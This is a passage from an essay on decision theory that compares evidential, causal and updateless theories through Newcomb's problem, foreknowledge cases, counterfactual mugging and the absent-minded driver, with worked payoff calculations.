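With the usual payoffs, *r*/*R* is 0.001. The table below shows what happens if *p* is 0.5 and she thinks the two possible values of ω are equally likely.

| What the extra data might show | σ² | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her type, so that ω is 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.2025 | $905,000 | $96,000 |
| A slight tendency, so that ω is 0.51 or 0.49 | 0.0001 | $500,200 | $500,800 |
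| Nothing relevant | 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The figures in the first row differ from the sorter's because Hoang's predictor fills the box for only 95% of type A players, instead of all of them. If the player learns that she is type A, and the predictor knows nothing else relevant, *p* becomes 0.95 and σ² becomes 0. One-boxing is then worth $950,000 and two-boxing $951,000. This is the tickle defence again, and σ² measures how much of the predictor's information the player still lacks.

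As Hoang notes, the predictor's near-omniscience is a feature of the player's beliefs about its data. Two players could face the same predictor and reach opposite conclusions because one thought it had read her diary and the other thought it had seen only her date of birth. To apply the model, a player needs an opinion about how the predictor's information compares with her own, and the predictor's past accuracy is just one kind of evidence about that.

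The theorem requires the predictor to have all the player's data. If the player has all the predictor's data, she can work out ω, and she should two-box as long as the coin toss gives her no information about her choice. Hoang has no theorem for the case he considers most realistic, where each has data the other lacks, but he expects that one-boxing would still look better the more the predictor knew. He values each choice by the conditional expectation that EDT uses, so a causal decision theorist could accept all the mathematics and still take both boxes.

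### What makes a Newcomb problem genuine?

Several authors have published conditions that a genuine Newcomb problem must satisfy. Neal compares his own thirteen with five that James Joyce gave in 2018:

| Subject | Joyce's conditions | Neal's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| How the predictor gets its information | first and second: it examines the player's brain state | any harmless examination, and perhaps the player's history |
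| How it fills the boxes | third | (e) |
| How accurate it is | fourth | (i) for an outside observer, (k) for the player |
| Whether the player can reconsider | fifth | (g) |
| Why the player believes the setup | none that Neal identifies | (j) |

Neal thinks that requiring a brain examination is too restrictive and wouldn't by itself make predictions very reliable. Joyce's first two conditions concern how the *predictor* knows about the player. The conditions on how the *player* knows about the predictor are Neal's (j) and (k) and the part of Joyce's fourth condition that corresponds to (k). Condition (j) requires the player to have evidence that she considers strong, and (k) requires that nothing else she knows should change her credence in the prediction, given her act.

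The impersonal problem shows why (i) and (k) have to be separate. Its predictor is right about everyone who performs one of the acts and wrong about everyone who performs the other, so (i) fails. Ben can still satisfy (k), because he doesn't know which act is which. With the sorter, (i) holds throughout, but (k) fails when the agent learns her type. EDT's advice depends on the credences that (k) describes, so an outside observer's record is useful to the agent only if it supports those credences.

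A player can meet condition (j) with a record, a rumour or a forged testimonial, if she finds the evidence convincing. Neal allows that the participants in Shafir and Tversky's experiment may have met it, although they were relying on a lie.

Bermúdez (2018) also gives a list, which Neal considers compatible with his own but less explicit. It covers Newcomb-like problems in general and emphasises that EDT and CDT must disagree. By that standard, (k) is stricter than necessary, since the player with credences of 0.769 and 0.287 violated it, yet EDT and CDT still recommended opposite choices. Bermúdez also challenges those who think that Newcomb's problem counts against EDT to describe a case in full and explain how a rational agent could come to have the conditional credences it requires, which (j) doesn't do.

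Neal offers his category-based predictor as an answer. He explains where its statistics come from, what its players must not know, and why some of them should apply its record to themselves. He accepts that real players would have much private knowledge, of an unusual upbringing, say, or of a clever argument they had just thought of, and that any of it might make them doubt the record. A predictor could reduce this risk by keeping its categories secret. So an agent in a genuine Newcomb problem of this kind may have to know how often the predictor is right without knowing exactly how it makes its predictions.

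## What if the information comes from the event it is about?

Ana's record of a thousand rounds bears on her own case because the same predictor made all the predictions. Nothing in her own round influenced what she saw. Decision theorists have also considered agents whose information comes from the future. Gallow defines *foreknowledge* as knowledge that is at least partly about a future event and is caused by that event. Knowing from past winters that it will snow in Toronto next winter isn't foreknowledge, but learning it from a time traveller who has seen the snow would be. So nobody can tell whether a belief is foreknowledge without knowing where it came from.

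Foreknowledge may be impossible, but Gallow points out that a rational agent might still take the possibility seriously, and then she needs to know how to choose. David Lewis wrote in 1981 that he had no firm views about such cases, which he thought "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

### Two coins and one credence

Suppose Ana and Ben are each 99% sure that a coin will land heads. Ana's coin is weighted and has a 99% chance of landing heads. Ben's coin is fair, but a time traveller who watched the toss has told him that it lands heads, and such travellers are right 99 times in 100 however the coin lands. Each can pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if the coin lands tails. Given their credences, the bet's expected value is 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 50 = −$48.50 for each of them, so both should decline.

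They decline, and both coins land heads. Betting has no effect on the toss, so if they had bet, both coins would still have landed heads and each bettor would have lost $50. The traveller would have told Ben the same thing, because the report depends on the toss. It therefore makes no difference here whether we hold the report fixed.

Ben's case can still be a problem for CDT. On Gallow's reading, Lewis's version of CDT evaluates an act by the objective chances of its outcomes at the time of choice. Ben's coin has an even chance of landing tails, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25. By this version of CDT, he should take the bet, although he is almost certain to lose.

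Gallow and Spencer, whose 2020 paper Gallow discusses, agree that this would be terrible advice, but they avoid it in different ways. Spencer denies that some kinds of foreknowledge are possible. He thinks, for example, that nobody can know from an oracle that a coin will land heads while it still has an even chance of landing tails. If the oracle gives you knowledge, the chance of tails is zero, and calculating with chances gives the right answer.

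Gallow leaves the chances unchanged and changes the counterfactual, relying on an observation by Sidney Morgenbesser. If you refuse a bet that a fair coin will land heads, and it does, "If you had bet, you would have won" seems certainly true, although the chance of winning was only 50%. When we suppose that you bet, we keep the actual result of the toss because your bet doesn't influence it. If Ben also keeps the actual result, he uses his credence of 0.99 in heads, and the bet is worth −$48.50 again. This seems the better repair, since it also explains what we say about ordinary coins.

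### Evidence that overrides chance

In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) argues that such cases reveal a conflict in Lewis's views. Lewis's *Principal Principle* requires, roughly, that your credence in an outcome match what you take its objective chance to be. Lewis made an exception for *inadmissible evidence*, direct information about how a chance process turns out, such as a crystal ball might provide. The traveller's report is inadmissible in this sense, so Lewis would agree that Ben's credence in heads should be 0.99. Price asks why evidence should override beliefs about chance when, according to Lewis, it shouldn't override beliefs about causes in Newcomb's problem.

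In one of Price's examples, God offers you a choice of two free bets on a fair coin. The bet on heads pays $100 if it wins, and the bet on tails pays $50. Satan, who can see the future, truthfully adds that the coin lands tails on about 99% of the occasions when you bet. The bet on heads is worth $50 and the bet on tails $25 if you go by the coin's chances, but they are worth $1 and $49.50 if you go by Satan's information. Lewis's exception seems to favour tails.

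Price then adds the option of not betting, which pays nothing. Satan's information now concerns what happens *given* that you bet, and Lewis's CDT doesn't allow the credences in its formula to vary with the act. Price concludes that CDT must use a credence of 1/2 and recommend heads. That would be strange. Nobody turns down a free bet, so adding the option not to bet shouldn't change the recommendation.

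A causal decision theorist can answer this. Her credence in tails, without supposing any act, is 0.99*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*), where *b* is her credence that she will bet. Tails is the better bet when this credence is above 2/3, which requires *b* to be above about 0.34. Since the bet is free, she should be nearly certain that she will take it, so CDT recommends tails with or without the extra option.

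Another of Price's examples is harder to deal with this way. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take $1,000 from a transparent box. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99% of those who take both. The payoffs and conditional credences are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and CDT recommends taking both boxes because taking the $1,000 doesn't influence the coin. Price thinks anyone who would use Satan's information to choose between heads and tails should use it here too.

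Price's remedy is to define causation by its use to a deliberating agent. Roughly, an outcome depends causally on an act if an ideal expert, reasoning from the agent's point of view, would treat the act as evidence for the outcome. Ned Hall had proposed something similar for chance, on which information from a crystal ball would be evidence that the chances are unusual instead of a reason to ignore them. On Price's definition, the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem can depend causally on the choice, and CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing.

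The definition would fail if it implied that people can rid themselves of a lesion by not smoking. To avoid this, Price imagines assigning acts at random. If the predictor is a seer who can foresee even random choices, people assigned to one-box will still get rich, but people assigned not to smoke won't have fewer lesions. Price holds that a deliberating agent should count only the correlations that would remain under random assignment, because she has to regard her choice as free of prior influences.

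Price allows that we could keep the ordinary notion of causation, but asks why causes should guide a choice when the evidence favors a different one. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, reply that two-boxing remains a cogent choice even when the agent has information from the future. They think each side's choice can look absurd to the other because each misses out on some money, but that this doesn't make either choice irrational. This reply doesn't give Price the explanation he wants, but he also owes the two-boxer an explanation of why she should care about evidence for things she can't change in the ordinary sense.

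Bourne and Caddick Bourne also consider a *predictor* with foreknowledge, who fills the opaque box after receiving an accurate record from the future of how many boxes the player takes. Here the player's act causally influences the contents, so CDT has a straightforward reason to recommend one-boxing. They think a causal decision theorist could still defend two-boxing, because she might decide to take both boxes, find at the last moment that she could grasp only one, and get the million. But that seems a poor reason to try, since succeeding would cause the opaque box to be empty. If the predictor had instead reached an equally reliable prediction by studying the player's past, CDT would recommend taking both boxes.

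### Should the report stay the same?

In Ben's first case, the report depended only on the toss. A report can also depend on the agent's own act. In an example that Gallow adapts from an unpublished paper by Roberts, it is Christmas Eve, and Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have to put a decorative sticker on one of the gifts. An oracle with news from the future tells you that the gift you put the sticker on contains the toy.

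Suppose you put the sticker on your own gift, and it contains the toy. If you had put it on your sister's gift, would she have got the toy? If we hold the oracle's report fixed, she would, and where you put the sticker seems to control what Santa did. If we hold Santa's decision fixed, she would have got the coal, and the report would have been different or false. We normally hold the past fixed, and the report came before your choice. But your choice helped to cause the report, so we can't change the choice and keep all of the report's causal history. Gallow holds Santa's decision fixed and lets the report change.

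Hitchcock proposed a different procedure in 2016. It differs from CDT in the order of two steps:

- **CDT:** update on the report, then suppose the act.
- **Hitchcock's theory:** suppose the act, then update on the report.

Suppose the toy is worth 1 to you and the coal 0. Before the oracle arrives, you think that Santa was equally likely to give the toy to either of you, and that you are equally likely to put the sticker on either gift. After her report, you know that the sticker is on the gift with the toy, and this gift is equally likely to be yours or your sister's. On CDT, your credence that you have the toy is now 1/2, and supposing that you move the sticker doesn't change it, so both acts are worth 1/2. On Hitchcock's theory, you first suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift and then update on the report. You are then certain that you have the toy, so this act is worth 1.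 Putting the sticker on your sister's gift is worth 0.

Gallow shows that the order makes no difference when an agent's information concerns only things her act can't influence. The order can matter when the information concerns effects of her act, as it does here, because the act helps determine which gift has the sticker.

Gallow defends CDT's answer by imagining that your sister is choosing instead, and that you can see into the gifts. She values the toy at $100 and would have to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. Whichever gift contains the toy, you can see that paying would waste her money. This is a good test of what the sticker does, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a choice should be judged by what the chooser knows, because your sister can't see into the gifts.

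### When the choice affects the event

We can now change Ana's and Ben's bets so that the origin of their information matters. Suppose betting delays the toss by a minute, so that a different toss takes place. The traveller reports the result of whichever toss happens. Ana and Ben still have a credence of 0.99 in heads, both given that they bet and given that they don't.

If Ana declines the bet, she can still say that it would probably have lost, because her coin would have been just as heavily weighted a minute later. If Ben declines, the traveller's report was about the earlier toss. Had he bet, a fair coin would have been tossed again, and the report he heard gives no information about that toss, so the bet would have been worth $25 on average. But if Ben bets, the report is about the later toss, and his bet is worth −$48.50.

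With *c* as his credence that he will bet, CDT therefore values the bet at

−48.50*c* + 25(1 − *c*) = 25 − 73.50*c*.

Declining is worth $0. CDT recommends that Ben bet if *c*, his confidence that he will bet, is below about 0.34, and that he decline if it is higher. Ana's bet is worth −$48.50 whatever she expects to do. EDT and Hitchcock's theory recommend that both Ben and Ana decline, since on both theories the report counts as evidence about the toss that Ben would get by betting.

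In a similar example from Gallow, you choose one of two coins to toss and know that it will land tails. He warns against inferring that the coin you toss will land tails whatever you do. You know only that the coin you actually toss will land tails, and you might have tossed the other one.

Foreknowledge can also make CDT favour whichever act the agent expects to perform. In *Pauper's Problem*, a soldier has a 10% chance of surviving tomorrow's battle without armour and a 90% chance with it, but the armour would cost his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive, without saying whether he buys it. In Gallow's version, his life is worth 10 to him and his savings 1. If he expects to buy the armour, CDT favours buying it, because it will probably save his life. If he expects not to, CDT favours going without, because he expects to survive unarmoured and buying it would only make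 him poor and expose him to a 10% risk of death.

| | Value of buying | Value of not buying |
|---|---|---|
| If he in fact buys | 10 | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 |
| If he in fact doesn't buy | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 | 11 |

CDT recommends buying the armour if the soldier's credence that he will buy it is above 1/5, and not buying it if his credence is below that. Bourne and Caddick Bourne quote a 1982 letter in which Lewis discussed a version of this problem and wrote that he had "no idea" whether it was rational to buy the armour. Bourne and Caddick Bourne add that a soldier who doesn't buy it keeps both his life and his savings, whereas a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind. The soldier gives up only a better chance of surviving, which he turns out not to need.

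Gallow agrees that a theory's advice shouldn't depend on what the agent expects to do, and has explored revisions of CDT that would remove this dependence. But he denies that foreknowledge causes it. In *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper described in 1978, you must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. The more confident you are that you will go to one, the more reason you have, according to CDT, to go to the other. Death uses only ordinary prediction, yet you face the same difficulty as Ben. This supports Gallow's thesis that foreknowledge creates no *new* problem for CDT, although it doesn't help Ben decide.

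Stern proposed another theory in 2021, on which an agent supposes an act while holding fixed whatever she has foreknowledge of. In his example, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken. Stern thinks you may as well smoke. Gallow adds the assumption that you are very confident nothing but smoking blackens lungs. Then if you smoke, you probably give yourself cancer that you could have avoided. If you find yourself not smoking, you have reason to think the oracle was wrong or you misheard her. Stern also discusses a version in which a rare genetic condition can blacken the lungs. Someone who doesn't smoke can then reasonably believe the oracle, and CDT's advice again depends on what the agent expects to do.

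A simpler case makes Gallow's objection clearer. You can take $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold this information fixed while you suppose that you take the $1, you still end up $100 richer. Stern's theory then permits you to take the $1, because holding the foreknowledge fixed removes the effect of your choice on your wealth, which is your reason to take the $100.

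### A friend who can see inside the box

Gallow's better-informed observer has a predecessor in discussions of Newcomb's problem. As *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* recounts, Schlesinger imagined in 1974 a well-wisher who can see into the closed box. The well-wisher will want the agent to take both boxes whether the closed one is full or empty. It seems foolish to reject the advice of someone who knows more than you and wants you to do well.

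Cavalcanti, who wrote the paper, replies that the advice contains no information. The friend would give the same advice whatever was in the box, so the agent learns nothing about the contents by hearing it. She would learn something if the friend told her what he could see, but then she could prove the prediction wrong whatever it was, like the contrarian with the transparent box. Even a simple machine could do this, so the argument doesn't require a special kind of free will. Cavalcanti therefore thinks the information must be unavailable to the agent, even if other people have it.

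The argument proves that a predictor can't be accurate about *every* agent who learns what is in the box. Some agents would leave the $1,000 behind even after hearing that the box was full, and the predictor could be right about them, as in the version with a transparent box. If the usual problem is to be one that any agent could face, we have to specify that the friend doesn't tell the agent what is in the box.

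Usually this is just a stipulation, but Cavalcanti thinks physics might enforce it in a related case. According to *hidden-variable* interpretations of quantum mechanics, measurement results depend on properties that nobody has observed. In certain experiments on pairs of particles, someone who knew these properties could use them to send signals faster than light, which could lead to inconsistent causal loops. If such signals are impossible, the agent can't learn the hidden properties even in principle, and a Newcomb-like problem can arise in which no friend could tell her the relevant facts.

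### Knowing what one will do

An agent might also have advance information about her own choice. According to Isaac Levi's slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", she can't then deliberate about that choice. Price defends a version of this idea. If someone tells Ana that she will one-box, she can make the claim false by two-boxing, so while she is deliberating she has an authority about her choice that no outside evidence can override. Price extends this to anything Ana could find out beforehand that is supposed to be correlated with her choice, whether as its cause or its effect.

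Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, thinks the slogan is too strong. If Ana decides to take only box B, she can predict that she will, and her deliberation justifies the prediction. Baker therefore distinguishes *deliberative* knowledge of one's future act, which rests on a conclusion about what to do, from *non-deliberative* knowledge, which might come from a brain scan, an oracle or past experience. He argues that only the non-deliberative kind excludes deliberation. If a brain scan has already made Ana certain that she will take only box B, it is hard to see what she could achieve by thinking about whether to do it.

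David Hunt objects that this way of thinking confuses what *will* happen with what *must* happen. Ana's belief that she will one-box doesn't imply that she can't two-box. Erik Carlson points out that she can believe a prediction and also believe that her own deliberation will cause the act. Baker accepts this, but says that she would then be deliberating when she already has a belief about what she will conclude, and it remains unclear how that could be rational.

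Another reply is that knowledge may leave room for doubt. A writer might know from experience that he won't finish a paper without a deadline, and still sensibly consider whether to finish it, because this could be the time he finds the willpower. In response, Baker restricts his principle to agents who are *certain* what they will do. The restricted principle is enough for his aim of showing that an omniscient and perfectly rational agent is impossible, but it doesn't rule out deliberating after a report from a source that is right 99 times in 100.

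Gallow isn't persuaded even by the stronger cases. Suppose an oracle tells you that you will take $1 when you could have $100. You should still take the $100, because the prophecy hasn't changed what either act would get you. Even if you knew in advance that you would take the $1, your choice wasn't inevitable. You could have deliberated, decided to take the $100, and become less and less confident in the prophecy as you carried out that decision. Gallow compares this to someone who knows he will stay in bed and miss an important meeting. That knowledge doesn't excuse him, because he would lose it by getting up.

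Gallow and Baker disagree mainly about whether an agent may reconsider what she already believes about her act. Gallow's agent can give up her belief in the prophecy while she deliberates, but Baker's omniscient agent can't give up hers, because she knows that any evidence against her beliefs is misleading.

### Do beliefs about causes already include the source?

In the bet that delays the toss, Ana and Ben have the same credence in each result given each act, but CDT advises them differently because Ben thinks that the toss caused the report and that betting would have led to another toss. These are present beliefs about causes, which the usual table of acts, states and credences leaves out. If the description includes them, the argument that present beliefs screen off history still works without a separate account of Ben's past.

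Whether the description of a decision problem needs to include how the agent learned its information depends on the theory. EDT uses only the credences given each act, so it can treat Ana and Ben alike. Price's theory also treats them alike, because it bases causal beliefs on what the acts are evidence for. To apply Gallow's CDT, we need to know whether the report concerned something that the act would have changed.

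Suppose finally that Ben forgets how he came to be 99% sure of heads. He thinks it equally likely that his coin is weighted like Ana's and that it is fair and a traveller told him the result. Betting would still delay the toss. On Gallow's CDT, the bet is now worth

½ × (−48.50) + ½ × (25 − 73.50*c*) = −11.75 − 36.75*c*,

which is negative whatever he expects to do, so he should decline. An observer who knows that the coin was fair, and that Ben declined, can still say that the bet would have been worth $25 to him on average.

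## Should a choice be judged from before or after the information arrived?

Ben and the observer judged his bet differently because they knew different things. An agent can disagree with her earlier self, who knew less, for the same reason.

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, who predicts perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You learn all this when Omega appears, tells you that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money.

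Before the toss, the two possible responses to tails have these expected values:

- paying: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = $4,950
- refusing: $0

Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0.

If you had heard the rules in advance, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing, and you would then have paid. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that you hear about the game only after the toss. He also stipulates that you will never meet Omega again, so you can't pay in the hope of a reward next time. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, and updateless decision theory recommends paying. *Updateless choice* means following the policy that is best by the beliefs you held before the observations arrived.

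We need only two acts and two payoffs to describe the choice after tails. Evaluating a policy also requires the observation sequences the agent might have received, the probability of each, and what happens in each. So the description has to include the heads case, even though she knows it didn't happen.

Suppose Ana's coin was fair and Ben's was weighted to land tails 999 times in 1,000. Each learns for certain that their coin landed tails. Under CDT and EDT, both should refuse to pay. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 for Ana and 0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −$89.90 for Ben. Under updateless choice, Ana should therefore pay and Ben should refuse. Paying is the better policy whenever the chance of heads was above about 1%. Ana and Ben do still believe different things about their coins, as a defender of present beliefs can point out, but the usual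 table would omit those beliefs once the result was known, and updateless choice needs them.

### The case for paying

With a perfect predictor, someone who gets a lift out of the desert and then keeps her money contradicts the description of her problem. Refusing to pay creates no such contradiction here, because people who pay and people who refuse can both see the coin land tails. The argument for paying therefore has to depend on the value of the heads branch.

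*another attempt to explain udt* argues that you win more overall by agreeing to pay, because by assumption your decision affects what happens on both heads and tails, and the two have equal weight. Learning that you are in the tails branch doesn't change this, because UDT never uses that information to discard the other branch.

Demski and Garrabrant support this with a card game that they consider equivalent. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob faces penalties of his own that give him a reason to report his true estimate. He can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

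| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows low cards only | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never shows a card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

If Alice would show a low card, then keeping quiet reveals a high one. To keep a high card secret, she therefore has to keep quiet about a low card too. This holds even though showing a low card seems obviously right when she is holding one, since it does her no harm.

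This is more persuasive than Omega's offer because people do keep secrets this way. In ordinary life they also have a causal reason to do so, since others learn from their behaviour. Alice plays only once, so she lacks that reason.

Leong says he doubted that one should pay Omega until he found what he calls the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 however it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result.

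| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pays on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pays on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pays on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pays | $0 | $0 |

Someone who pays on both results always gets $9,900, and someone who never pays always gets nothing. Leong raised the example in a discussion of Michele Campolo's essay *Decision Theory is multifaceted*. Campolo replied that once you have seen heads, it is best to refuse and be someone who would have paid on tails, which gets you $10,000. Leong answered that this policy works only half the time, and that if you refuse because you have seen the result, you would also have refused after seeing the other one.

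Leong is right that "refuse on the result I see and pay on the other" isn't a policy, because if the other result had happened, you would have been looking at that one. But as Campolo points out, Omega's prediction about tails is already settled when you see heads, so refusing still saves you $100. A causal decision theorist will therefore refuse and leave with nothing.

One can also pay in Leong's game and refuse in Nesov's, as an EDT agent would. When she sees heads in Leong's game, she doesn't know what Omega predicted about tails, and paying is evidence that she would have paid on tails too. If 99% of people respond the same way to both results, paying is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 100 = $9,800 and refusing is worth 0.01 × 10,000 = $100. In Nesov's game, tails has already ruled out the reward, so paying can't be evidence that she will get it. Leong's game shows that it can be expensive to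 ignore what one would have done in other circumstances, but not that one should give up money for the sake of circumstances that never arise.

### The case for refusing

Once the coin has landed tails, paying the $100 gets you nothing. The person who would have benefited from your paying is the one you would have been if the coin had landed heads, and you know it didn't. On Hedden's view, rationality no more requires you to follow the plans you would have made earlier than to follow a stranger's.

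The obvious objection to refusing is that people who refuse do worse on average. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes the traditional answer, that being irrational can be to your advantage. In one of his examples, Stormy has discovered Donald's indiscretion and is considering blackmail. If Donald refused to pay and exposed her as a blackmailer, the indiscretion would come out and both would suffer. She knows he would rather pay, so she has a reason to threaten him. If he were known to be irrational enough to expose her anyway, she would leave him alone. Donald would benefit from being that kind of person, but it doesn't follow that exposing her is rational once she has threatened him. Omega likewise rewards people for being disposed to pay. You can accept that it may be rational to acquire that disposition if you get the chance, and still think that paying is a mistake.

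A supporter of updateless choice will answer that a theory shouldn't count a disposition as irrational while recommending that agents acquire it. The complaint is reasonable, but the traditional view separates the question of which dispositions it would be good to have from the question of what to do now, and these do seem different.

Refusing also follows from a principle that Schwarz discusses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a post about Arif Ahmed's work. The principle forbids choosing an act that you know will leave you worse off than an alternative you can identify. Anyone who pays on tails knows she would be $100 better off refusing. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to violate in some cases.

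Extending the principle again, from sequences to policies, would count against refusing in Leong's game, because the person who never pays knows she would have got $9,900 by always paying. But she actually makes every choice in a sequence, while a policy includes responses to things that never happen. So she can accept the principle for sequences and reject it for policies.

### Evidence from the next act or from the whole plan

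EDT can take policies into account to varying degrees. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent who acts, observes something, and acts again. Her policy responds to her own past acts as well as to her observations. A *hidden state* contains facts about her that she can't observe directly. Her acts can be evidence about this state, so an evidential agent has to decide which acts to count as evidence.

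They find two natural ways to extend EDT. The *action version* conditions on the agent's next act, and the *policy version* also conditions on what her policy tells her to do later. They find only one natural extension of CDT, because an agent who imagines intervening on her acts gets no evidence from them. They prove that intervening on all her later acts gives the same probabilities for her next observation as intervening on the next act alone.

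The two forms of EDT disagree in an example about a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. Half the population has it. An agent can prevent the sickness by going to a doctor, which has a utility of −4. If she doesn't go and has the parasite, she gets sick, which has a utility of −10. A healthy person who doesn't go always meets a kitten, while an infected person who doesn't go meets one with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten has a utility of 1, but 80% of infected people who meet one pet it, compared with 20% of healthy people. Both versions of EDT therefore recommend leaving the kitten alone.

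Going to the doctor is worth −4 on either version. For an agent who doesn't go, the calculations are as follows:

- **Action version.** She has a 0.4 chance of getting sick without meeting a kitten and a 0.6 chance of meeting one. If she meets one and leaves it alone, the chance that she is infected falls to 1/21. So not going is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.3.
- **Policy version.** She also conditions, from the start, on her plan not to pet a kitten. The chance of getting sick without meeting one falls to 10/31, and the chance of meeting one rises to 21/31. Not going is now worth (10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.5.

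The first agent goes to the doctor, but the second doesn't. According to Everitt and colleagues, the second agent is reassured by the thought that she wouldn't pet a kitten if she met one.

Their figure, however, depends on giving a second act to everyone who skips the doctor, even an infected person who has met no kitten, for whom the act makes no difference. The calculation gives that person an even chance of doing what the policy prescribes. If we leave out this idle act, only people who meet kittens can depart from the policy, and most of them are healthy. Following the policy then becomes slight evidence of infection, not going to the doctor is worth about −5.1, and both versions recommend going. If we instead condition on how the agent *would* treat a kitten, whether or not she meets one, not going is worth −2. So to treat a policy as evidence, we have to specify which histories would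 test it.

The policy version is still not updateless. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box before she chooses, and the predictor is 99% accurate. On the policy version, taking one box is worth $990,000 whether or not she looks first. But if she looks and sees the million, she will want to take both boxes. They require policies to be *time consistent*, meaning that the agent still considers the policy best at each later step, and looking and then taking one box fails this requirement. Both EDT agents therefore avoid looking. On the action version, looking and then taking both boxes is worth $501,000, so the agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid free information. An updateless agent could look without harm, since she would take only the opaque box whatever she saw.

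CDT agents can also lose a lot of money because they can't rely on their later selves. Suppose that before the prediction, such an agent can spend $300,000 on a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. She signs it, takes one box, and ends up with $700,000. An agent who could follow a plan to take one box would not need the contract.

CDT's advice also depends on how the modeller represents uncertainty. Everitt and colleagues show that a modeller can move uncertainty from the hidden state to chance in the environment without changing the probability of any act or observation. This can change CDT's advice, but it never changes the advice of either version of EDT. Everitt and colleagues leave open how a modeller should decide where the uncertainty belongs.

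### Games with forgetful players

Game theorists can also mark on a game tree what each player can observe. An *information set* is a group of points in the tree that a player can't tell apart when she has to act. Her strategy is a policy that assigns an act, or probabilities for her acts, to each information set.

A player has *perfect recall* if she never forgets what she knew or did. More exactly, whenever two points belong to the same information set, she passed through the same earlier information sets and performed the same acts on the way to both. If she has perfect recall, anyone who knows the tree and her present information set can therefore work out her history, as far as she could observe it, without a separate record of how she got there.

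Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's *absent-minded driver* lacks perfect recall. He has to leave the motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, and passing both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another. The two exits therefore form a single information set.

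If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. On his plan, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so it seems reasonable for him to have a credence of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 that this is the first. He considers changing the probability at both exits to *q*. By his present credences, the new plan is worth

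3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*).

When he reaches an exit, his expected payoff is 1.6 if he keeps *q* at 2/3 and 1.8 if he lowers it to 1/3. So he seems to have a reason to change a plan that was the best when he set out, although he always knew that he would reach an exit and not know which one it was. If he follows the new plan throughout, his average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry observed that the problem disappears if the driver treats himself as choosing only at the exit where he is. Suppose he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whatever he does here. Then continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Neither is better, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

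Which calculation applies depends on what would happen if the driver changed his mind. Joseph Halpern argued in 1997 that a game tree can leave open what a player knows and remembers. The driver's tree shows that he can't tell the exits apart, but not whether he would keep a new plan adopted at the first exit or go back to the old one by the second. An information set describes what he can distinguish at one point, which may not be enough to describe how his beliefs and plans develop.

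Counterfactual mugging is hard to draw as a tree for a different reason. As Campolo notes, some of its payoffs depend on acts in another part of the tree: what you get on heads depends on what you would do on tails. We could avoid this by supposing that on heads, Omega runs a simulation of you that hears "tails" and must decide whether to pay. The real person on tails and the simulation on heads would then be in the same information set. If you thought you were equally likely to be either, paying would be worth $4,950 to you even after Omega asked for the money.

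Supposing that you might be a simulation removes the conflict only by taking away your knowledge that the coin landed tails. It can also give the wrong answer. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, offers $100 on heads, and runs two simulations on heads. Judged beforehand, a policy of paying is worth −$0.50. But if you think you are equally likely to be the real person or either simulation, your credence in heads is 2/3, and paying seems to be worth 2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 101 = $33. You have counted the same $100 twice, once for each simulation. The absent-minded driver makes the same mistake when he changes his plan, because he counts one benefit at two points on the same path.

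### Which earlier beliefs?

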